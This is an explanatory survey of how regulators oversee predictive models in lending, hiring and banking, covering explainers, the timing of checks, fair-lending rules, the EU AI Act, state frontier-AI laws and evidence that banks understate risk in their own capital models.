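| Lender's complex model, agnostic explainer | 0.130 | 0.1564 |
| Lender's complex model, targeted explainer | 0.131 | 0.1555 |
| Lender's own simple model | 0.123 | 0.1959 |
| Regulator's simple model | 0.142 | 0.1752 |

The two explainers perform almost equally well for the regulator. Blattner and colleagues point out that each relies on a history of credit problems, which predicts both ordinary defaults and membership of the rejected group.

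They also conclude that both sides prefer a complex model with an explainer to any simple model. This is true for the regulator, but for the lender it depends on who chooses the simple model's coefficients. If the regulator chooses them, as the theory assumes, the lender's loss is 0.142 and the lender prefers the targeted explainer. If the rule requires a simple model but lets the lender choose the coefficients, its loss is 0.123 and it prefers the simple model.

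A rule of that second kind would be a poor one, because the lender's own simple model leaves both sides worse off than having no rule, in both the recession and group cases. Limiting a lender to five features makes its predictions worse without making it care about recessions or group gaps.

The regulator could make an explainer more acceptable to the lender by asking for a smaller change. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred coefficients, so the last part of the change adds a lot to the lender's loss and benefits the regulator little. If the regulator required three quarters of the change, the lender's loss would be about 0.122, just below its loss with its own simple model, and the regulator would keep about 94% of the benefit of the full change.

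The effect on actual lending is small. Among people who would default in a recession, the lender approves 64.8% with no rule and 63.5% with the targeted explainer. The difference is small partly because of how the experiment handles approvals. The reported rates imply that every model approves almost exactly 85% of applicants, which suggests that Blattner and colleagues approved the 85% with the best scores instead of everyone with a score above 85%. A more cautious score then changes who gets a card but not how many people do. A regulator that fears a recession would probably want fewer risky loans, and this comparison can't show whether an explainer would achieve that.

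The recession is also very artificial. Real recessions raise default rates by different amounts for different people, and some rejected applicants would default in good times too. The simulated regulator also knows exactly who is at risk, which a real one would have to estimate.

### Testing the explanation tools

Lenders often use commercial tools to explain their models, and a regulator might want to rely on the results. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of tools from seven companies and several open-source tools. FinRegLab, a non-profit research group, ran the study with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, who also worked on the credit card experiment. The researchers used every tool to explain the same credit models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features.

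Nobody knows the true explanation of a complex model, so the researchers checked whether each tool's answers were useful. For example, when a tool named the features most responsible for a gap between groups, they gave both groups the same distribution of those features and measured how much the gap shrank. They also tested whether improving the named features changed the model's predictions more than improving randomly chosen or closely related ones.

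Some tools passed these tests, but others did no better than random choice. The difference between the best and worst tools was larger for complex models, where a regulator most needs help. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) adds that no tool was best at every regulatory task. A regulator that lets a lender choose the tool could therefore get a useless explanation, which is another reason for the regulator to calculate its own summary.

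Even good tools sometimes identified different features. One might attribute a low score to mortgage payments 30 days late, and another to payments 60 days late. Most of these differences disappeared when Blattner, Stark and colleagues grouped related features. A regulator might get more stable results by asking about mortgage delinquency as a whole.

The study also tested what companies would do with the explanations. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper from the same project, reports that two companies suggested dropping the features most closely tied to group gaps. This barely improved fairness and often made predictions much worse. Automated methods, such as including the group gap in the training objective or searching many combinations of features and settings, did better. Their improvements also held up on new data with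 a different mix of applicants.

The explainers in the credit card experiment leave every feature available, so these results don't count against them. When a lender drops a feature, the model can often reconstruct much of it from related ones. A required regression coefficient is harder to evade this way, because it covers the score's overall relationship with the feature, including any part that comes through related features. But the results suggest that a regulator worried about group gaps should consider asking lenders to search directly for fairer models. The companies in the study were trying to find such models, though, and a lender that preferred its existing model would have less reason to search hard.

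### People and real lenders

Blattner and colleagues assume that the regulator understands its five numbers perfectly. An experiment for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority suggests that people can find even simple explanations hard to use. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five fictional credit decisions and paid them for correctly judging whether an algorithm had made a mistake. They randomly assigned each person one of four kinds of explanation.

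People who saw only a list of the data available to the algorithm did best on average. Those who learned more about how it worked felt more confident but made worse judgements. The list helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant, but made it harder to spot incorrect data. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information can hide an error, or lead people to check whether the algorithm followed its rule instead of whether the rule was sensible. Trained bank examiners would probably do better than members of the public. Still, a regulator should test how many features its staff can use before it demands a longer explainer.

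*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 real personal loans from a large US online lending platform. An audit like this doesn't need a simulated lender, but it studies decisions made under existing rules. To find out whether explainers work as the theory predicts, a regulator would have to impose the requirement on some real lenders and compare their new models with those of lenders not subject to it. The regulator could then see whether the lenders under the requirement left the rest of their models alone, as the simulated lender did, or changed them to get around it.

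## Checking before training, before deployment or after the outcomes

The regulator in the credit card experiment checked the lender's model after training but before anyone used it. A regulator can also act earlier, by ruling out some inputs or types of model before training starts, or later, by waiting to see who gets loans and who defaults. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares these options.

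*Rule timing* is the stage that a rule concerns, which can be the training procedure, the finished model or the outcomes. *Scrutiny timing*, a separate choice, is when the overseer checks that the builder complied, either at that stage or later.

| The rule concerns | Check before training | Check before deployment | Check after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training procedure | A lender lists its inputs to get a licence to train | A lender files proof of its inputs before launch | Investigators examine the inputs after a complaint |
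| Finished model | Impossible | The regulator tests the model before launch | The regulator tests the model after a bad outcome |
| Outcomes | Impossible | Impossible | The regulator compares approval rates |

Checking late can save the overseer a lot of work. A regulator that bans race as an input could wait and examine only the lenders whose approvals show a large racial gap, instead of examining every lender's data before launch.

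In the model, the builder has training data τ and will use its prediction function in conditions θ, such as a boom or a recession. The data give it some idea of what θ will be. It chooses a function f_τ, and θ then determines its profit, the overseer's payoff and the visible outcomes g_θ(f_τ). The three kinds of rule are:

training rule: f_τ must belong to a fixed set F₀

finished-model rule: f_τ must belong to a set F_τ, which can depend on the training data

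outcome rule: g_θ(f_τ) must belong to a set G_θ

A training rule can't adapt to the data, because the overseer fixes F₀ before anyone has seen the data. Outcomes depend partly on θ, which the builder doesn't control, so an outcome rule is an imprecise check on the builder's choices. A finished-model rule avoids both problems, for example by requiring that no better model was available given the data. But the overseer then has to examine the model, and perhaps the data too, which usually takes more work than counting defaults.

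### A worked example

Gillis and colleagues illustrate this with a lender that can choose one of three models. A risky model lends to many people, a conservative one lends only to very safe borrowers, and an imprecise one adds noise. The payoffs depend on whether times turn out good or bad.

| Model | Lender, good times | Lender, bad times | Regulator, good times | Regulator, bad times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
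| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The training data look promising three times in four, and good times then follow with a probability of two thirds. In that case the regulator expects 3 from the risky model and 2 from the conservative one, so it prefers the risky model, as the lender does. The data show that bad times are certain one time in four. The regulator then wants the conservative model, but the lender still prefers the risky one.

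The next table shows what happens under different rules, where c is the cost of inspecting a model. The fourth row follows from a variation that Gillis and colleagues mention without working out its payoffs.

| Rule | Model if data look promising | Model if data show bad times | Lender's average profit | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Risky | Risky | 4 | 2 |
| Ban the risky model before training | Conservative | Conservative | 2.5 | 2 |
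| Cut profit to −6 after a bad outcome | Conservative | Conservative | 2.5 | 2 |
| Cut profit to 0 after a bad outcome | Risky | Conservative | 3.25 | 2.75 |
| Inspect every model before deployment | Risky | Conservative | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
| Inspect only after a bad outcome | Risky | Conservative | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

Banning the risky model gives the regulator the same average result as having no rule. But under the ban the regulator always gets 2 and never −1, so a very cautious regulator would prefer it. Another possible training rule would hide the data's warning from the lender, but this would achieve nothing because the lender would choose the risky model anyway.

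The severe penalty deters the lender from using the risky model even when the regulator wants it used. After seeing promising data, the lender would expect 6 × 2/3 − 6 × 1/3 = 2 from the risky model and 3 from the conservative one.

The milder penalty works much better. The regulator does better with it than with either kind of inspection, so these numbers alone are a weak argument for inspecting models. But the penalty also punishes bad luck. One time in four, the lender uses the risky model with the regulator's approval, bad times follow, and the lender loses its profit of 2, an average loss of 0.5.

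Outcome penalties can also fail if the lender has too little to lose. Suppose the warning in the data is less reliable, so that good times still follow it 40% of the time. The regulator prefers the conservative model, which gives it 2 instead of 1.4. But if the worst the regulator can do is take away the profit, the lender expects 2.4 from the risky model and 2.2 from the conservative one, so it chooses the risky one. The threat of a loss of 1 would deter the lender, provided it would have the money to pay.

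If the regulator could impose any penalty or payment, it could rely on outcomes alone. It would charge the lender the difference between the lender's profit and the regulator's payoff, so that the lender's net payoff would equal the regulator's. In the example, it would charge the lender 3 for using the risky model in bad times and pay it 1 for using the conservative model. Few regulators could do this, because they would need to know both payoffs and have the power to pay lenders as well as fine them.

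### Inspecting only after something goes wrong

Inspecting every model before deployment is better for the regulator than having no rule only if an inspection costs less than 0.75. If the regulator inspects only after the risky model has led to a bad outcome, it inspects one time in four, and the rule is still better than none at a cost of up to 3 per inspection. The inspection establishes what the training data showed, so a lender loses heavily if it ignored a warning but keeps its profit if it was merely unlucky.

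The threat has to be credible. In the example, the lender always complies, so inspections never turn up a violation. A regulator might then stop inspecting to save money, and lenders who expected this would go back to the risky model. Gillis and colleagues assume that the regulator commits to its policy in advance. They also assume that it learns what was in the training data, so in practice a lender would have to keep the data and a record of how it trained the model.

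Checking an algorithm only after a bad outcome is a poor choice if that outcome would be disastrous or hard to reverse. A hospital should test a screening tool before it can miss any tumours, even if most tools would pass. Gillis and colleagues favour earlier checks where the risks are high, or where the overseer is more cautious than the builder.

### When outcomes are informative enough

An overseer can learn more about a model from outcomes when the training data closely resemble the conditions in which the builder uses it. If promising data in the example were never misleading, a lender that did what the regulator wanted would never have a bad outcome, so even the severe penalty would do no harm.

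Luck with individual borrowers mostly averages out. Suppose a lender's model gives each of 10,000 similar loans a 95% chance of repayment. If the model is right, about 500 borrowers will default, and chance will rarely change this number by more than 50. If 800 default, the regulator has good reason to suspect the model. But if a recession cuts the chance of repayment to 70%, about 3,000 will default under the same model. A regulator can probably rely on outcomes to judge a credit card model in ordinary years. It would learn much less from them about how a lender prepared for a recession, and it might have to wait ten years for one to happen.

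Gillis and colleagues see two main reasons to use a training rule instead. One is that later checks may be too burdensome, for example if the overseer can't easily get the data. The other is that the disagreement may be about the inputs themselves, as when a regulator objects on privacy grounds to lenders using people's medical records. Collecting some data, such as fingerprints or face scans, is dangerous in itself, so an overseer may also want to check compliance before training starts.

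An overseer can combine the approaches. Gillis and colleagues suggest that if an explainer has too few features to capture the whole disagreement, it could cover some features while a training rule bans others.

### Why human decision-makers offer no middle stage

A bank can give its loan officers a manual and later count whom they approved, but between those two stages nobody can write down exactly how an officer will decide each future case. The officer may not know, and may behave differently during a test. Gillis and colleagues argue that this leaves only rigid rules beforehand or blunt ones afterwards. In the revised version, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) write more cautiously that human decisions "often" lack a middle stage. A bank does have a middle stage if its officers mechanically add up points on a paper scorecard, because a regulator can test the scorecard.

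A prediction function is fully specified before anyone uses it, so a regulator can run it on thousands of invented applicants or on a simulated recession without any real person being refused a loan. Gillis and Spiess proposed such *stress tests* in 2019, taking the idea from bank regulation. In a stress test, the regulator examines a few applicants (rows of a data table) rather than the few features (columns) covered by an explainer. Stress tests may be easier to carry out, and they suit disagreements about particular kinds of applicant better than disagreements about particular features.

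Gillis and colleagues compare this stage to car safety regulation. US regulators set safety standards that new car models must meet before they go on sale, and can order recalls if problems appear on the road. It can be harder to say when deployment begins for software. A vendor that tries a screening tool at one hospital before selling it widely is still developing it, but its errors already affect patients.

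If the regulator can see only a simple description of the model, it again needs a targeted description. In the worked example, a description that distinguished the imprecise model from the other two would be useless, because neither party wants that model.

### Fair lending and less discriminatory alternatives

Laws on algorithms combine these timings in different ways and also differ in what they require. Gillis and colleagues distinguish a *mandate*, which requires particular conduct, from an *evaluation obligation*, which requires a company to assess and document risks but lets it decide what to do about them.

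US discrimination law has long used outcomes to decide when to examine a model. In a typical disparate-impact case, a plaintiff or regulator first shows that a practice produces worse outcomes for a protected group. The company must then show that the practice serves a legitimate business need. It can still lose if a *less discriminatory alternative* would meet the same need with a smaller gap. Gillis and colleagues point out that the case starts with outcomes but depends mostly on how the company designed its model. The overseer sees approval rates first, and gets the model and data only if the gap is large enough to justify an investigation.

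A lender can look for an alternative by training many models and comparing their accuracy and gaps. This kind of automated search did well in FinRegLab's tests.

The law has to specify how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce an approval gap. The targeted explainer in the credit card experiment removed the gap but made the lender's predictions worse, so a lender could reasonably argue that such a model doesn't meet its business need equally well. If the law counts only alternatives that cost the lender nothing, many large gaps will remain. Otherwise, a court has to decide how much profit the lender should give up for a smaller gap.

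A lender that likes its existing model can also do a poor search for alternatives. It can try only a few, or define its business need so narrowly that only the existing model meets it. A health insurer could do the same by defining its need as predicting patients' costs instead of their illness.

Chance can mislead even a lender that is sincerely searching for a fairer model. Suppose the lender trains 20 models, all with a true approval gap of 6 points, and tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 applicants from each group. With approval rates near one half, chance alone will make the smallest measured gap about 2 points on average. The lender would think it had found a much fairer model, so it should measure that model's gap again on new applicants before relying on the model.

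It also matters who has to prove whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. A plaintiff usually lacks the data to train one, and a lender can't try every possible model. Under rules New Jersey adopted in December 2025 for housing and mortgage cases, a company whose practice harms a protected group must prove that no less discriminatory alternative would serve its legitimate interest, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). This gives a lender a strong reason to search for alternatives before anyone complains.

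Federal credit rules have moved in the opposite direction. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule, effective July 21, that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The bureau holds that the Act doesn't recognise liability for disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped considering disparate impact in its supervision and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination instead.

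The ban on using race as an input remains, and so does liability for intentional discrimination. But under this regulation, a lender can now keep a model with a large gap between groups even if an equally accurate model would have a smaller one, and it doesn't have to look for such a model. According to GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the bureau expects lenders to save on compliance and legal costs but has no data to estimate how much. It also acknowledges that some consumers may lose legal protections or find credit harder to get.

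Two lawsuits challenge the rule. NFHA (2026), an alliance of fair-housing groups, argues in a complaint filed in May that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent legal authority. NFHA's co-plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI, two companies that sell statistical analysis and software (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

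The Fair Housing Act also applies to mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. In January 2026, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations. Removing them wouldn't overturn the Court's decision, but lenders would have less guidance on how to comply.

State law therefore matters more than it did. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The same month, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact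 rule*). A lender can compare models' racial gaps without giving any model access to race, but choosing a model because of its gap does take race into account. If courts object to that, searching for less discriminatory alternatives would become risky for lenders.

### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

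The main result is an *impact ratio*, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. City officials and job applicants see these ratios but not the model. They also don't learn how well it predicts job performance, so they can't tell whether a fairer tool would work as well.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the tool, though it might be sued under other discrimination laws. An employer can also avoid the audit by giving the tool a smaller role, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or "substantially assist" it. The employer also chooses the auditor, so the auditor may not be independent.

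### The EU's conformity assessment

The EU AI Act uses all three kinds of rule. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties start at different times. Article 5 bans some practices, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For "high-risk" systems, which include most tools for hiring and credit scoring, Article 9 requires a risk management system and Article 10 sets standards for the training data. After deployment, providers must monitor how their systems perform, and Article 79 lets national authorities investigate systems that present a risk.

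Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that it meets the Act's requirements. Gillis and colleagues describe how an outside "notified body" can check the documents and refuse to certify a system. But under Article 43, providers of hiring and credit-scoring systems assess their own systems. An authority normally sees the provider's declaration and an entry in a database. It can demand the technical documentation and training data later, so for these systems the Act works much like the inspection after a bad outcome in the worked example. That inspection takes less work because the provider has to prepare the documents in advance.

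Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires sufficiently representative data and a search for biases that could lead to discrimination. The builder still chooses what the model predicts, what kind of model to use and how to trade accuracy against gaps between groups. It doesn't have to adopt the least discriminatory model it could have built. A lender with a well-documented model could therefore comply and still choose a different model from the one the regulator would.

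### State laws on the most capable AI models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws governing companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, requires them to report incidents within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

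A safety framework is a company's own account of how it will assess and limit severe risks. Under the California law, the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. This lets the state hold the company to the safeguards the company chose without knowing which safeguards are best. But a company willing to take more risk can promise less. Both states see the published framework and learn about serious incidents soon after they happen, but neither law routinely gives officials access to the model.

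Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, adds an outside check. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could find out whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders can't tell just by reading it. But a company that releases several models a year could have some in use for months before the next audit.

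Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in Congress in December 2026. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, allowing earlier checks, and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

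## Banks that build the risk models their capital depends on

Banks have supplied their supervisors with their own risk models since the 1990s. No other industry has spent as long making the predictions that its overseer uses to regulate it.

The supervisor uses a bank's own risk models to decide how much *capital* the bank needs. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses first. A bank that lends $100 million, using $92 million of deposits and $8 million of capital, can lose $8 million before it fails. Owners usually prefer to put in less, because deposit insurance or a government rescue covers part of a large loss. The supervisor wants enough capital for the bank to survive a bad year.

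The Basel rules, an international agreement, set the minimum:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount of the loan

Under the first Basel accord, from 1988, an ordinary company loan had a risk weight of 100%, however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks either keep the fixed weights or use their own models once a supervisor had approved them. The main model estimate used to set capital is the *probability of default*, the chance that a borrower will default within a year. For an unsecured loan of $100 million, lowering this estimate from 0.49% to 0.38% reduces the required capital by about $660,000, from $5.85 million to $5.19 million.

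A low estimate doesn't prove that a bank is cheating. The bank may know the borrower well, or it may have built a bad model in good faith.

### German company loans

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares default estimates that affected capital with estimates that didn't. German supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans under its own models and others under the fixed weights, and it reported default estimates for both. The data cover 2008 to 2012 and include loans of at least €1.5 million from the 45 German banks that had chosen to use their own models.

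Many companies borrowed from two of these banks, one that already used its own model to set the capital for its loan and one that didn't yet. Both banks were estimating the same probability of default, because a company that defaults on one loan normally counts as defaulting on all of them. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that didn't.

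Loans under the banks' own models also defaulted more often than the banks had reported. The table divides these loans into four equal groups by reported risk. The last two columns show the capital required per €100 of unsecured lending.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults ÷ reported risk | Capital, using reported risk | Capital, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
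| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

In total, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, 76% more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. Some of the pattern in the table would appear even if the banks were honest, because the loans with the lowest estimates will include many whose risk the banks underestimated by accident. By the same reasoning, the loans with the highest estimates should have defaulted less often than the banks reported, but they defaulted more often.

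Behn and colleagues looked for signs that banks knew their own models underestimated risk. Banks charged an average of 8.8% interest on loans assessed with these models, compared with 7.9% on other loans, even though they reported the first group as safer. They also charged more under their own models when the loans were to the same company in the same year. However, the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and could do so for only a small part of the sample. Banks with less capital, which had more to gain from a low estimate, also reported lower risk for the same company than banks with more capital did.

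Another explanation is a "winner's curse". If a company borrows from whichever bank is most optimistic about it, even honest banks will end up with borrowers whose risk their models underestimate. The underestimates came mostly from loans made after the reform, and banks didn't lower their estimates for existing loans when these moved to the new system. This fits a winner's curse as well as it fits cheating, since a supervisor would have noticed lowered estimates. Behn and colleagues can't rule out a winner's curse, but it wouldn't explain why banks charged more for loans they considered safe, and it doesn't obviously explain why banks short of capital were more optimistic.

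They also found evidence that rigid rules had not prevented banks from correcting their models. Risk weights tended to be lower and losses higher where banks could also estimate how much they would lose after a default, instead of using the regulator's figure. If rigid rules had been the problem, banks with this extra freedom should have done better.

### Trading losses

Default estimates are hard to check because defaults are rare. Suppose a bank has 500 loans, each with a reported default risk of 0.38% and a true risk of 0.49%. The supervisor would expect 1.9 defaults a year, but the true average is about 2.4. Even if defaults were independent, it would take roughly 25 years to distinguish that gap from chance.

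Banks' trading provides a much faster test. A bank reports its *value at risk*, a loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A day with a bigger loss is an *exception*. An honest bank with a good model should average about 0.63 exceptions per quarter however risky its trading is, because riskier trading should also raise the value at risk it reports.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted exceptions at 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, using 497 quarterly observations. When a bank's capital ratio fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. The comparison adjusts for banks that are always bad at modelling and for quarters in which markets surprised every bank.

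This doesn't fully account for a bank that was unprepared for the 2008 crisis, lost capital early and then kept being surprised by its losses. Begley and colleagues therefore used a threshold in the penalties. A bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements, so a bank with four has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank with five exceptions may have a slightly worse model than one with four, but probably not by enough to explain that difference.

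Most of this evidence comes from one crisis. The banks averaged 1.52 exceptions per quarter in 2007–2009, but only 0.09 before and 0.15 afterwards, so in calm years they tended to overstate their risk. That caution does little to help a regulator, who needs accurate reports most in a crisis.

The penalties look weak. Required capital for trading is the value at risk over ten days, multiplied by a factor that rises from 3 to 4 as exceptions accumulate. Suppose a bank's true one-day figure is $100 million. Scaled up to ten days, that is $316 million, so at a factor of 3 an honest bank needs $949 million of capital. If the bank reports $70 million instead, it needs only $664 million at first. If its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, it will have about 13 exceptions in a year instead of two or three, and the factor will rise to 4. That raises its required capital to $885 million,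 which is still less than the honest bank needs. The risk that the supervisor will forbid it to use the model should be a stronger deterrent.

*Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022) uses data on 17 banks from 2002 to 2019 and also concludes that the penalties are too weak. Banks that had more often understated their risk were less likely to report switching to a model that required more capital.

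### Different estimates for the same loan

In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's default risk. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Across a whole portfolio, the difference between a bank with little capital and one with a lot was up to one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

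An optimistic bank might honestly see less risk and also choose to hold less capital. Plosser and Santos tested this explanation by comparing each bank with itself over time, and the link between capital and reported risk remained. The link was stronger when the borrower was a private company, because outsiders have less information with which to contradict the bank. The estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates on loans those banks had arranged, although a bank that believed its estimates should have priced its loans to match.

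Some of the 15 banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet determine their capital, so they had less to gain immediately from low estimates.

Banks also disagree honestly about risk. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks often gave very different estimates for the same loan, but only a few were consistently high or low. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace disagreements to differences in credit models as well as to incentives and private information.

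Studies disagree about which borrowers' risk a cheating bank would underestimate most, so neither pattern is strong evidence of cheating. Required capital rises steeply with estimated risk for safe borrowers and more slowly for risky ones. Behn and colleagues argue that a cheating bank should therefore lower its estimates most for safe borrowers, where a small cut saves the most capital, and they find that pattern. Plosser and Santos use the same relationship to argue that the bank must make bigger cuts for risky borrowers to save a given amount, and they find bigger cuts there. The link between low capital and low risk estimates is better evidence of cheating, because all three studies find it, with different data.

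A supervisor can also compare banks' estimates for the same borrower, without building a model of its own. But Plosser and Santos warn that banks might then report whatever they expect other banks to report.

### A penalty for surprising losses

Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, asks how a regulator could make honest reporting a bank's best choice. The solution is to penalize a bank heavily for high losses only if it reported an optimistic model.

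Suppose a bank is either safe, with a 95% chance of low losses, or risky, with a 76% chance. Only the bank knows which. Under the fixed risk weights, a safe bank would earn $9.5 million on average and a risky one $8 million, so the regulator has to offer each at least that much to use its own model. It offers these terms:

- A bank that reports the optimistic model keeps $10 million if losses are low and nothing if they are high.
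- A bank that reports the conservative model keeps $8 million either way.

A safe bank that reports honestly earns 0.95 × $10 million = $9.5 million. A risky bank that pretends to be safe earns 0.76 × $10 million = $7.6 million, so it prefers to admit the risk and earn $8 million. The regulator learns which bank is risky and can set the right capital for each, without paying either more than it would have earned anyway.

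This works because the two kinds of bank have clearly different chances of low losses. If lying costs the bank nothing else, the condition is

(risky bank's chance of low losses) / (safe bank's chance) ≤ (risky bank's alternative profit) / (safe bank's alternative profit)

Here, 0.80 is less than 0.84. If the risky bank had a 90% chance of low losses, it would earn $9 million by lying, and the penalty would not deter it. A supervisor can then help by making it costly to get a false model approved.

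The penalty also fails if the models disagree only about disasters. Suppose both models predict low losses in 95% of years. In the other 5%, a safe bank loses 6% of its loans and a risky one loses 12%. A bank that reports the optimistic model holds only 4% capital, so either loss bankrupts it and leaves nothing for the regulator to take. The regulator can still take money in ordinary years, but those are equally likely for both kinds of bank. Any terms that give an honest safe bank $9.5 million on average would therefore give a lying risky bank the same amount, which is more than the $8 million it would earn by being honest.

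Colliard suggests that the regulator could promise to rescue troubled banks only if they had reported high risk. If it can't make that promise, it can pay risky banks more to report honestly, which costs $1.5 million per bank in the example. Or it can require banks that report low risk to hold enough capital to survive until their losses show which model was right, but then banks that really are safe would lend less than they should.

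### When closer monitoring backfires

Requiring a bank to hand over every model it builds, so that it can't withhold unfavourable ones, can lead it to build worse models. Leitner and Yilmaz (2016) show in *Regulating a Model* that this can happen even if monitoring costs the regulator nothing.

In one paper's example, scaled up here to millions of dollars, a bank has $100 million in cash and owes $100 million. It can spend the cash on a project that returns $200 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Four situations are equally likely.

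| Situation | Chance of success | Average gain or loss from the project | Bank's other assets | Average gain or loss to the bank's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −$80m | $30m | −$17m |
| 2 | 40% | −$20m | $30m | +$22m |
| 3 | 40% | −$20m | $80m | −$8m |
| 4 | 80% | +$60m | $100m | +$60m |

The regulator wants the project to go ahead only in situation 4. The owners also want it in situation 2. If it fails there, the creditors get $30 million instead of $100 million, and shifting losses onto them is worth an average of $42 million to the owners.

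The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation exactly, a crude one that only detects situation 1, or both. If the regulator sees everything and the bank builds the detailed model, the regulator allows the project only in situation 4, and the owners gain $15 million on average. With only the crude model, the regulator allows the project in situations 2, 3 and 4, because it is worthwhile on average across the three. The owners then gain $18.5 million, so the bank doesn't build the detailed model.

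If the regulator looks only at what the bank chooses to show, the bank builds both models and shows the regulator the crude one. It then uses the detailed one to avoid the loss in situation 3, which benefits everyone because the project would hurt the owners too.

If the bank instead owes only $80 million, it builds the detailed model even if the regulator will see it. The owners can then shift less of the loss onto creditors, so they have more to gain from avoiding bad projects.

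| Bank's debt | What the regulator sees | Project goes ahead in | Average gain to owners and creditors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | Every model | Situations 2, 3 and 4 | $5m |
| $100m | Only what the bank shows | Situations 2 and 4 | $10m |
| $80m | Every model | Situation 4 | $15m |
| $80m | Only what the bank shows | Situations 2 and 4 | $10m |

In the general version, the regulator chooses the probability that it will discover the hidden models. Full monitoring is best when the bank gains a lot from information, because the bank will build good models anyway. It is also best when the bank gains very little, because the regulator would have to give up almost all monitoring to encourage a better model. When the bank's gain is between these extremes, the regulator may do better to monitor less.

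The German interest rates suggest that banks may keep two views of risk, one for supervisors and a more accurate one for pricing loans. But those data don't show whether closer monitoring would have led banks to build cruder models. The theory also assumes that the regulator can't require a particular model. In practice, German supervisors approved a model only if the bank had already used it internally for three years. This rule makes it harder to build a model just for the regulator, though a bank can still adjust the inputs or override the results.

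### Should the overseer publish its own test?

An overseer that distrusts the builder's model can build its own. The US Federal Reserve does this in its annual *stress test*, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The results help determine how much capital those banks must hold. The overseer then has to decide how much to tell the banks about its model.

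*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) examines whether a regulator should reveal its stress test model to banks. If the regulator publishes the model, banks can game it by buying assets whose risks it underestimates. If the regulator keeps the model secret, banks may avoid good investments for fear of failing the test.

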